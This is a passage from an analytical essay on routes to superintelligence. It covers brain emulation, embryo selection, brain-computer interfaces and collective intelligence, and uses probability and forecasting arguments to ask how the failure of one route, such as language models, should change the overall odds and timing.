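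Marcus can point to real successes for hybrids of language models and symbolic methods. In January 2024, DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads. A language model suggested extra points and lines to draw, and a symbolic program used strict rules to deduce what followed. That summer a second hybrid, AlphaProof, wrote proofs in a formal language that a computer could check, and helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard. A year later, however, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard while writing their proofs in ordinary language. Symbolic checking makes results more trustworthy and provides rewards for training, but the evidence no longer supports the idea that mathematical reasoning at this level requires a symbolic component.

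**Evolutionary program search** is a form of artificial evolution, one of the methods on Chalmers's list. In DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, another program scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. It also improved work scheduling in Google's data centres, recovering 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Like reinforcement learning, it works only where a program can score the result.

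Some of these alternatives rely on language models themselves. AlphaEvolve needs a language model to suggest changes, and so did AlphaGeometry, so a weakness in language models would hold back both. World models and continual learning depend on language models much less, although they also use neural networks and a lot of computing power. Patel thinks that language models will help to create their own successors. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he compares them to fossil fuels, which were not renewable but did not lead civilisation to a dead end. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then to build systems on Sutton's lines. Sutton instead expects that people who begin with human knowledge will get locked into it, as he believes has happened every time before. A failure of language models would therefore delay Sutton's route if Patel is right, but might hasten it if Sutton is right, by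 freeing money and researchers for the alternatives.

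## How far along are the routes that do not run through machine learning?

World models, continual learning and evolutionary program search all rely on machine learning, so a critic who doubts machine learning as a whole can dismiss them together. That would leave copying a brain, improving brains biologically, connecting them to computers, and joining people and machines into networks. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) called the breadth of such projects "one of the strongest arguments for the likelihood of the Singularity", a stronger claim than he had made in 1993. He said hundreds of thousands of researchers were involved in his list of routes, many without knowing they were part of the enterprise. But that count includes AI researchers, and many people can work on something for a long time without getting near superintelligence.

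### Whole brain emulation

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap that divides emulation into three tasks: scanning a brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a working model, and running the model on a computer, with a real or virtual body. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues review what has happened since in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). They distinguish an emulation, which works for the same internal reasons as the original, from a simulation, which only has to match its outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well. But if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

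Scanning at this level of detail destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

| Animal | Neurons | Human brain has more by a factor of | Best map so far |
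|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 | 290 million | Whole nervous system (1986) |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 610,000 | Whole brain (2024) |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1,200 | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain (2025) |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain (2024) |

The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as the whole fly brain, and software has found 523 million synapses in it. But by early 2025 people had checked only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. When the map of the human sample first came out, people had checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

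Checking also accounts for most of the cost. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report on mapping a whole mouse brain. The report estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 microscopes running for about five years, and that human checking would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. A newer AI system called PATHFINDER reportedly makes checking 84 times faster. If that held for a whole human brain, the cost would fall to roughly $100 billion, which is enormous but no longer absurd, though nobody has tried the system on anything close to that size.

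A complete wiring map would not be enough to emulate a brain. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans for forty years and still can't emulate it. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues switched on worm neurons with light and recorded how others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. Electron microscope maps show very little about those chemicals.

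Modelling the fly has gone better. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from the fly connectome. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The team adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, using the response of one feeding neuron to sugar. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right. That is impressive for so crude a model, and it suggests that wiring alone determines a good deal of what some circuits do. But the predictions mostly concerned feeding and grooming. The model's neurons also do not fire until something stimulates them, and it leaves out most chemical signalling.

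In March 2026 a start-up, Eon Systems, appeared to claim much more. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon connected an emulation of over 125,000 neurons to a virtual body and produced several behaviours. Its chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* recounts neuroscientists' objections that Eon had combined existing models of the brain and the body, and that the system seemed to lack anything that acted as the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success. The objections look right. The virtual fly may walk and groom because of the software that controls its legs, so its behaviour doesn't show that the model brain works like a fly's.

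Running a model is the smallest of the three problems. A Chinese team has simulated 86 billion simple neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The simulation has as many neurons as a human brain but is not a copy of one, because the team inferred the connections from brain scans in which each point is three millimetres across.

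The computing power a real copy needs depends on how much biological detail it must include. The 2008 roadmap estimated 10¹⁸ operations per second if a network of spiking neurons is enough, 10²² if the model has to follow each neuron's electrical behaviour in detail, and 10⁴³ if it has to follow single molecules. Only the first is within reach of today's largest machines, and the last is hopelessly out of reach. Zanichelli and colleagues say researchers don't yet know which details are necessary. They propose to find out by studying worms, fish and flies, where researchers can map the brain and also record activity in most of it. They can't do this in a mouse, because light scatters too much to image single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. Emulating a mammal therefore requires a reliable way to infer what neurons do from how they look, which nobody has yet.

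Brain emulation also has a record of bad forecasts. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, said in 2009 that a detailed, functional artificial human brain was possible within ten years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* now puts human emulation "likely a few decades away". Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so more money could speed it up considerably. But researchers have not yet emulated even a worm's brain, so "a few decades" still seems optimistic.

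### Choosing embryos

Embryo selection is the form of biological enhancement with the clearest arithmetic. In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs. It can then read each embryo's DNA and predict a trait from it, and the parents can choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over a random choice is

gain = s × m(n),

where s is the standard deviation of the predicted scores among the embryos, and m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten embryos m is 1.54, and for a hundred it is only 2.51, so having many more embryos helps surprisingly little.

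Shulman and Bostrom used this formula in a 2014 paper with s = 7.5 IQ points, which gives 7.5 × 1.54, or about 11.5 points, for the best of ten. The 7.5 can be derived from IQ's standard deviation of 15, which means a variance of 225. If genetic differences that a test could read account for half of that, their variance is 112.5. About half of this lies between families, which leaves 56.25 among the embryos of one couple, and the square root of 56.25 is 7.5.

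The calculation assumes a test that captures all of this genetic variation. If the test explains only a fraction f of the differences in IQ between people, then s is 15√(f/2). In a large 2018 study, James Lee and colleagues produced a genetic score that explained 7 to 10 per cent of the differences in cognitive test results. With ten embryos, that gives a gain of 4 to 5 points. But the score partly reflects differences between families, such as how educated parents bring up their children, which don't help in choosing between siblings. Correcting for that roughly halves the gain. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points for couples with ten usable embryos, which many couples don't have.

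Companies have since claimed larger gains. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that one, Heliospect, was telling clients to expect more than six IQ points. Choosing among ten embryos would yield six points only if the test explained about 13 per cent of the variation in IQ, excluding any effect of family background. Larger genetic studies may well produce such a test, since the limit in Shulman and Bostrom's calculation is much higher.

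Selection is also slow because people take decades to grow up. A generation lasts 25 to 30 years, and a child conceived in 2027 would probably finish a doctorate in the 2050s. At 2.5 IQ points per generation, ten generations would take at least 250 years and add 25 points, bringing an average child to 125, a score that millions of living people already exceed. Shulman and Bostrom thought ten generations of near-perfect selection would add less than 130 points. IQ scores that high have no clear meaning, because there has never been anyone in that range to test.

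Embryo selection could matter sooner by producing more very able people. If everyone used Shulman and Bostrom's version once, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 80. That might speed up science, including AI research, but those people would not be superintelligent.

A proposal called iterated embryo selection would remove most of the wait between generations. Technicians would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and select again. Each round would take perhaps six months. Biologists have bred healthy mice from eggs made from stem cells. In 2025 a team in Oregon made human eggs from skin cells, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Even if the technique were perfected, the genetic scores would have to remain accurate for combinations of genes that no person has ever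 had, and the resulting child would still need years to grow up.

### Connecting brains to computers

A brain–computer interface reads signals from the brain, and some also send signals back. Most of the implants in use today are for people who can't move or speak, and their performance is usually measured against what a healthy body can do. Neuralink's N1 has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the brain. By the company's 2025 figures, three paralysed people had used it for more than 4,900 hours in total. Users have controlled a cursor at up to 8 bits per second, which is equivalent to choosing one of 1,024 targets every 1.25 seconds. Neuralink's engineers manage about 10 bits per second with an ordinary mouse.

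Implants that decode attempted speech have also improved quickly. In 2023 a team at Stanford enabled a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly to produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in English conversation, but about one word in four was wrong. The next year a team at the University of California, Davis, reduced the error rate to about one word in forty for another patient, at around 32 words a minute.

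These are wonderful results for the patients, but even a perfect version would only let them talk and use a computer as well as everyone else. To make anyone superintelligent, an interface would have to do something that eyes and hands can't, and Bostrom doubts that it would. The eye already sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, and the brain has a large region devoted to making sense of them, so in his view the bottleneck is in understanding what comes in. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated that people act on information at only about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, playing a video game or solving a Rubik's cube. If conscious thought is really that slow, most of the extra capacity of a faster connection would go unused.

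A defender could reply that these measurements are only of behaviour. Billions of neurons process a problem before a person puts the answer into words, and an implant might access that processing directly. Nobody has shown whether it could. Over long periods, devices can record single spikes from at most a few thousand neurons at once in any animal, and from far fewer in people, so an experiment to test this is a long way off.

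Vinge adopted the writer David Brin's idea that a computer would act as an extra layer of cortex, with as much processing power as the user wanted, while the biological part supplied desires and goals. Most of the additional intelligence would then come from the computer, so somebody would have to build an intelligent one first.

### Networks of people and machines

Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller minds that vastly outperforms any existing system across many very general fields. Existing systems include whole companies and the scientific community, so a group must do more than outperform its cleverest member. Modern science might have qualified if the comparison were with the systems that existed in the Stone Age.

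Groups can outdo their members. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. This result goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. But it requires members who are right more often than not. If each had a 40 per cent chance, the majority would be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Voting also only chooses between answers that somebody has already thought of, and the errors are often not independent, because people who read the same newspapers tend to make the same mistakes.

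In 1999 more than 50,000 people, advised by strong young players, voted on moves in an internet chess game against Kasparov. They gave him a very hard game and lost. Ten years later a few dozen mathematicians working together on a blog found a new proof of a difficult theorem in about seven weeks, which was fast but still recognisably the kind of thing mathematicians do.

In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave groups of two to five people a variety of tasks and found that groups that did well on one tended to do well on the others. The members' average intelligence predicted a group's overall performance only weakly. How evenly they shared the conversation and how well they read other people's emotions predicted it better. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tried to reproduce the result in 2017 and found instead that individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between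 groups. Neither finding suggests that better teamwork could lift a group far beyond the human range. Coordination also gets harder as groups grow, because the number of pairs who may need to talk is n(n − 1)/2, which is 45 for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand.

Vinge thought the machines had more room to grow than the people, whose number stops at a few billion. He listed another route, Digital Gaia, in which practically every object would contain networked sensors and processors. In 2010 he called it "clearcut" and credible. Such devices have spread since then, but it is hard to say what would show that they had become intelligent as a whole, and Vinge doesn't suggest a test in his notes.

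A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The teams did gain on tasks that involved creating something and on tasks where the people were better than the AI to start with. Most of the experiments used older systems and simple ways of working together, so the average may change. But if the machines keep improving, people will contribute less and less, and the network will effectively become the AI route.

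### Routes that may stop at human level

A route can reach human level and stop there, so Chalmers requires an extendible method, one that people can keep improving to get more intelligent systems. He rules out emulation more firmly in some places than in others. The New Atlantis, reporting on a talk he gave, says he denied outright that emulation is extendible. In the published paper he says only that it is "not obviously" so, and that emulation alone is "not clearly a path" beyond the human level, though a few lines later he says flatly that it will not be enough by itself.

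A perfect copy of an ordinary person would be no cleverer than the original, but it could run faster. At a thousand times normal speed, an emulation would do a century of thinking in about five weeks, and its owners could run many copies. Chalmers stipulates that speed alone does not count as intelligence, so by his definition the copies would still be at the human level. Some readers will find this too strict, since a million tireless researchers working at that speed might change the world as fast as anything Vinge had in mind. The emulations could also look for ways to improve themselves, testing each change on a copy and discarding the failures. Emulation would therefore quite likely lead to an extendible method, and Chalmers's argument requires only that the first method is extendible or soon leads to one that is.

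Embryo selection turns reproduction into a method that people can extend, as Chalmers thought genetic engineering might, but only by a little each generation and with no guarantee of how far it can go. Interfaces look less promising, because adding electrodes improves the connection but leaves the brain as it was. Networks improve as they add members, until the difficulty of coordinating them cancels the gains. For both interfaces and networks, the software is the part that engineers can keep improving, which brings the question back to AI.

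### The AI inside the other routes

Emulation now depends on machine learning too. Neural networks trace the neurons in the microscope images, and without them the human labour would be unaffordable. In an early fly project, a person took about 11 hours to trace each neuron. In a later one, software did most of the tracing and people spent about 19 minutes checking each neuron, but the project still took 33 person-years. The speech implants use one neural network to turn brain signals into likely sounds and a language model to pick the most plausible words. Embryo selection depends least on AI, because the scores that clinics use to choose embryos come from simpler statistics, but it is also the slowest route.

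Whether an argument against AI also rules out another route depends on the kind of AI that route needs. A program that traces a neuron through a stack of images already works, and would keep working if scaling language models failed. A brain–computer interface on Brin's plan needs an intelligent machine that doesn't exist yet, so an argument that nobody can build one would also rule out that route.

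## How much should the failure of one route lower the odds?

The failure of one route doesn't rule out the others, but it should usually make superintelligence seem less likely. The size of the change depends partly on how promising the failed route had seemed, and even more on why it failed. Probability theory shows how to calculate the change, but nobody knows the right numbers to use.

### Routes that have nothing in common

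Suppose there are several routes, and route i has a chance pᵢ of reaching superintelligence. Suppose also that they are independent, so that learning what happened to one says nothing about the rest. The chance that they all fail is then the product of their separate chances of failure, and

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Take four routes with invented chances of 50, 20, 10 and 10 per cent. They all fail with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.676, or about 68 per cent. (Adding the four chances would give 90 per cent, which is too high because it counts a future in which two routes succeed twice.)

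If the first route turns out to be hopeless, the other three all fail with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648. The chance that at least one route succeeds therefore falls from 68 per cent to about 35 per cent. It would be a mistake to conclude that there will be no superintelligence, or to stay at 68 per cent because there are other routes. If one of the two weakest routes had failed instead, the chance would have fallen only to 64 per cent.

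People who agree that a route has failed can reasonably lower their odds of superintelligence by different amounts. Someone who thought language models were the only serious prospect should lower them a great deal. Sutton never expected much from language models and is confident that researchers will find something better, so he has little reason to lower his.

### Routes that need the same thing

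Real routes are seldom independent. Suppose that all four need some shared condition, such as cheap computing, and that it has a 60 per cent chance of holding. Without it they all fail. Each route's own chance stays as it was, so its chance of working when the condition holds must be higher: 0.5/0.6, or 83 per cent, for the first route, 33 per cent for the second, and 17 per cent for each of the others. Suppose too that once the condition holds, the routes succeed or fail independently. The total then takes two steps:

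1. If the condition holds, all four fail with probability 1/6 × 2/3 × 5/6 × 5/6 = 0.077, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.923.
2. The condition holds with probability 0.6, so the total is 0.6 × 0.923 = 0.554, or about 55 per cent.

The chance that at least one route succeeds has dropped from 68 to 55 per cent, even though no route has failed and each is as likely to succeed as before. Successes now tend to occur together, in the futures where the condition holds, and a second success in the same future doesn't raise that chance.

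Suppose the first route fails because of a flaw in its own design that is no evidence about the shared condition. The condition still has a 60 per cent chance of holding. If it holds, the other three routes all fail with probability 2/3 × 5/6 × 5/6 = 0.463, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.537. The overall chance that at least one route succeeds is therefore 0.6 × 0.537 = 0.322, or about 32 per cent.

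If we learn that the first route failed but not why, the failure is also evidence against the condition. Of 100 possible futures, the condition holds in 60, and the first route works in 50 of those. The route fails in the other 10 and in all 40 futures where the condition is missing. Only 10 of the 50 futures in which it fails have the condition. The chance that the condition holds therefore drops from 60 to 20 per cent, and the chance that another route works is 0.2 × 0.537, or about 11 per cent.

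| What we learn about the first route | Chance that the condition holds | Chance that another route works |
|---|---|---|
| It failed because of a flaw of its own | 60% | 32% |
| It failed, for unknown reasons | 20% | 11% |
| It failed because the condition is missing | 0% | 0% |
| It failed because of a flaw of its own, and the work showed that the condition holds | 100% | 54% |

The figure in the last row is almost as high as the 55 per cent we started with. A project can fail and leave the odds of superintelligence about the same if it also removes a doubt that applied to every route. The odds therefore depend more on why a project failed than on the fact that it failed. A reader in 1969 who had heard only that "neural networks failed" would have had more reason for pessimism than one who had followed Minsky and Papert's proof and seen how little it covered.

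An unexplained failure is also more informative when people had expected success. If one of the 10 per cent routes failed for unknown reasons, the total would drop only from 55 to 50 per cent, because unlikely routes usually fail whether or not the condition holds.

In the example, the condition is all or nothing and every route needs it equally. In reality, some routes have more in common than others. World models and continual learning both use neural networks and a great deal of computing, so an unexplained failure of language models should make us somewhat more doubtful about both, but it should hardly change anyone's view of embryo selection.

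### Computer hardware as a shared condition

Three of Vinge's four routes need better computer hardware. Hardware had improved steadily for decades, and this trend was his main stated reason for expecting greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge expected the software to take many false starts, so he thought machines would become self-aware only after their hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain.

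The trend he relied on is closely related to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That doubling has slowed. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Is the singularity right around the corner?* (2019) warned that it might stop between 2020 and 2025, because electrons leak through barriers once transistor parts become small enough. It did not stop, and manufacturers have since introduced several more generations of chips, but each one costs more to develop and brings a smaller improvement than was usual in the 1990s.

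As SelfAwarePatterns noted, Kurzweil and others trusted that some new technology would take over from silicon, such as graphene, chips modelled on the brain, or quantum computers. This is the appeal to other routes applied to hardware, and the odds work the same way. Having several possible successors gives better odds than having one, but they could all turn out to be too expensive.

A slowdown in Moore's law affects some routes more than others. Developers of language models can partly make up for it by buying more chips and by designing chips that do little except the arithmetic neural networks need. Emulation is more vulnerable because, by the 2008 roadmap's estimates, modelling each neuron's electrical behaviour takes 10,000 times the computing power of a network of simple spiking neurons. That is about 13.3 doublings, which would take 27 years at two years per doubling and 53 years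 at four. Embryo selection needs little computing, so a slowdown would hardly affect it.

People disagree about how much AI itself depends on hardware. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Shulman argued that hardware has driven more of AI's progress than human effort, because computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy asked in reply whether any amount of hardware would let a chatbot built like ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, compete with a modern language model.

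In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano showed that whether hardware or algorithms matter more depends on the goal. His example was the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship. Modern algorithms could have won that tournament with about a fiftieth of the computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of the computing to less than a thousandth, so by that measure hardware mattered far more. But if the goal is to play as well as a program from 2015, algorithms matter more, because no realistic amount of hardware would make the old ones good enough. Since better algorithms can partly make up for slower chips, the AI routes all depend on having enough computing power for the best methods known at the time, which is a looser condition than Moore's law continuing.

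If scaling language models fails because computing has become too expensive, emulation and most other kinds of AI would be held back too, and the estimate should fall a long way. It should fall less if scaling fails because systems learn too little about the physical world from text, as LeCun believes, since people working on world models could still use the data centres.

### Where the money and people go

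So far, we have assumed that the failure of one route doesn't change the others' chances of success. In practice, a failure can free up money and researchers for the other routes, as the disappointing pretraining runs of 2024 did for reinforcement learning.

Suppose the first route fails because of its own flaw, and the extra effort raises the other three routes' chances of success under the shared condition from 33, 17 and 17 per cent to 50, 25 and 25 per cent. If the condition holds, the probability that all three fail is then 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.281, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.719. Multiplying this by the 0.6 probability that the condition holds gives a total of about 43 per cent. That is higher than the 32 per cent without the extra effort, but lower than the original 55 per cent.

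People and money can also leave the field altogether, as happened in Britain after the Lighthill report and when Widrow's group switched to signal processing. Investors who had lost a lot of money on language models might be slow to fund another plan for superintelligence, however different its method.

Skills and equipment also move more easily between some routes than others. An engineer who has trained language models can train world models within months, but she doesn't have the skills to run a fertility clinic. Vinge expected results from AI to often be useful in intelligence amplification, and vice versa. Where that holds, some of the work on a failed route remains useful for related routes. None of this helps if the condition the routes share is missing, because the extra money would then go to routes that can't work either.

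### How the list changes the guess

The probabilities in such a calculation are guesses, and people guess differently depending on how the possibilities are divided up. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches, such as a flat battery or a fault in the fuel system. People estimated how often each branch was to blame. *Fault Trees* reports that when the diagram split one branch into two, people gave that kind of fault more importance in total.

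The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later built a general theory around results like this one. According to Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description A has some support s(A), which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. A person who compares A with its alternative B judges the probability of A to be

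P(A, B) = s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)).

If A₁ and A₂ are two separate ways in which A could happen, then s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂), because a detailed description reminds people of possibilities they might overlook in a general one. Splitting A into parts therefore tends to raise its judged probability, and splitting the alternative, B, tends to lower it. In one experiment, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58 per cent. Their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73 per cent.

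Similarly, a reader might give "AI" a modest chance, then give a higher total to direct programming, machine learning, artificial evolution and emulation, although the second list contains nothing new. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, warns that arguments from many alternatives can mislead in this way. Small errors in each estimate also add up quickly. If ten independent long shots have a 1 per cent chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 10 per cent, but at 5 per cent each it is 40 per cent. Few people can tell by intuition whether an untried technology deserves 1 per cent or 5.

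Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found this inflation in only some of their experiments. They also found the opposite, with the parts adding up to less than the whole. The study of the car that won't start also produced a result that helps the defender. When the researchers left three main branches out of the diagram, people should have raised the probability of "all other problems" from about 8 per cent to 47 to cover the missing causes, but they raised it only to 14. Anyone who judges the Singularity by a short list of routes may likewise give too little weight to unlisted methods.

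### Too many steps

Critics can make the opposite error by breaking an outcome into a long series of steps that must all succeed. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger Jeff Kaufman quotes his explanation and disputes part of it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky's main example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50 per cent chance at each stage, or about 2 per cent overall (0.5⁶), but Trump won the nomination.

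Yudkowsky finds three faults in estimates of this kind. First, each probability should assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded, but people rarely adjust enough for successes they have only imagined. A candidate who has survived four stages, for example, is evidently stronger than he looked at the start. Second, forecasters overlook other ways of reaching the same point, so they treat optional steps as compulsory. Third, people avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough steps. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give a combined probability of 11 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if each step is put at 95 per cent.

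Yudkowsky called Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that he had used conditional probabilities, that he knew of no serious alternative to the path he described, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that it is hard to take imagined successes fully into account. But he defended the method because it makes people think through the steps, and businesses use it fairly successfully to predict how many website visitors will become customers.

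Kaufman is right that multiplying probabilities is fine, provided that each one is conditional on the steps before it. A critic of the Singularity may reasonably list what must go right: affordable hardware, a method that generalises, steady funding, no catastrophe, and machines that are good at designing their successors. But the critic must then allow for how these affect one another. Funding, for example, would probably be much easier to get in a world that had already found a method of learning as good as the human one.

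Defenders gain from splitting the estimate into routes and critics from splitting it into steps, so a careful estimate should come out about the same either way. In Kaufman's example of a failure, someone says there is a 50 per cent chance that their country will go to war, but also gives a 50 per cent chance each to war with Russia and war with China. Those figures are consistent only if the country would never fight one without the other. Otherwise at least one of them is wrong, and the person has to reconsider them.

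### What happens to the date

A sound objection to one route often affects when we should expect superintelligence more than whether we should expect it. Suppose that, of the four independent routes, the first will succeed by 2040 if it succeeds at all, and the others can't succeed before 2060. Initially, the chance of superintelligence is 50 per cent by 2040 and 68 per cent eventually. If the first route fails, the chance before 2060 falls to zero and the eventual chance falls to 35 per cent. Someone choosing a career or planning a pension would learn a great deal from that, even though superintelligence would remain a real possibility in the long run.

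Something similar happened with Yudkowsky's own forecasts. In *Sites* (1996), a message to a mailing list, he announced an essay called "Staring Into the Singularity". *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes the essay's calculation, which relied on the same speed loop as Solomonoff's. Yudkowsky calculated a date of 2021 from the then-current speed of computers, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. Papworth compared this to an old joke about Elvis impersonators, whose numbers had grown so fast that they would make up a third of the world's population by 2019.

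Yudkowsky (1999) soon gave other dates in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he proposed 2010 as the target for a self-improving AI and thought 2005 would be better still. He wrote that he was "not projecting the course of the future", and chose 2010 as a deadline for building the AI before dangerous nanotechnology arrived. Missing that target is therefore no evidence against a forecast. In the same year, however, he also made a forecast, giving 2020 as "the most realistic estimate".

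By 2021 he had rejected this whole way of setting dates. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is a dialogue in which he argues with an imaginary Moravec, who expects human-level AI around 2010 because a supercomputer will then match the brain's 10¹³ operations per second. The hardware arrived on schedule, in 2008, and the AI did not. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available, which one can plot on a graph;
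- how much people know about building minds, which is much harder to measure;
- how much computing power an AI would need at each level of knowledge, about which "we know almost nothing".

The available computing power rises, and the amount required falls as people learn more, so he expects there to be enough at some point. Nobody can say when, because the required amount over time is unknown. He adds that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet no one would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers first received 20 watts. He thinks counting the brain's operations is no better a guide, because a machine would use operations so differently.

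Several commenters thought he had been unfair to the real Moravec. Christiano read Moravec as expecting the great changes sometime between 2010 and 2030, and the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that Moravec treated hardware as something researchers need before serious work can begin. On that reading, we can use a hardware trend to estimate when AI becomes feasible, but not how long people will then take to build it.

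Yudkowsky's objection would therefore have been enough to reject the 2021 date even before that year passed. It also weakens the case for Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030, which rested largely on the same kind of trend. But it doesn't weaken the case that human-level AI will come eventually. Yudkowsky still believes it will, on the grounds that human brains show the problem can be solved and that people keep making progress on it.

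A delay can still lower the chance of ever reaching superintelligence, because it leaves more time for something to end the research. If each year brings a 0.5 per cent chance of a war or lasting ban that ends it, a 20-year delay reduces the chance of success by about a tenth. A delay also gives slower methods time to contribute. Embryo selection has little to offer if superintelligent machines arrive in 2040, but if they have not arrived by 2100, two or three generations of selected children could have grown up and joined the research.

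## Are there objections that hold whatever the route?

A single objection could rule out every route to superintelligence, including those nobody has thought of yet, if it showed that something they all need is impossible. Conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine in this way. Several arguments against the Singularity look just as general because they concern intelligence or research as such and mention no particular machine. To help check whether they are, we can replace the machine with an enhanced person or an emulated brain and see whether the reasoning still works. We can also apply the argument to the evolution of humans from apes, since an argument that would have ruled that out must be flawed.

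Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, gives the fullest set of such arguments in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That claim is narrower than Vinge's Singularity because it requires both machines and runaway self-improvement. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, and he disputes only the assumptions about growth. One of his five reasons concerns the burden of proof, and the other four are reasons to expect growth to slow.

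Thorstad cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. He compares this with a 1960 forecast by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, who fitted a similar curve to the world's population and found that it would become infinite in 2026. The population is now about 8 billion and growing more slowly than it was in 1960. Their curve had fitted the earlier population well, so a good fit to past data is poor evidence that such growth will last.

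### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. His most relevant figure comes from Nicholas Bloom and other economists, who found that the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Manufacturers kept up with Moore's law only by putting far more people and money into research.

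This objection passes the first check because Thorstad attributes the difficulty to the problems themselves. Enhanced people or emulations would also find that the easier ones had already been solved. He admits that machines have one advantage, since they can keep a large stock of knowledge in memory, which people find increasingly hard.

But falling productivity doesn't by itself prevent an explosion. In those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort had to double only about four times (2⁴ is 16, close to 18). So each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings of transistors. If the chips had been doing the research, each doubling of transistors would have doubled the research force, far more than was needed to offset the fall in productivity. This history therefore supports Thorstad when people do the research, but it supports his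 opponents if the product can do it.

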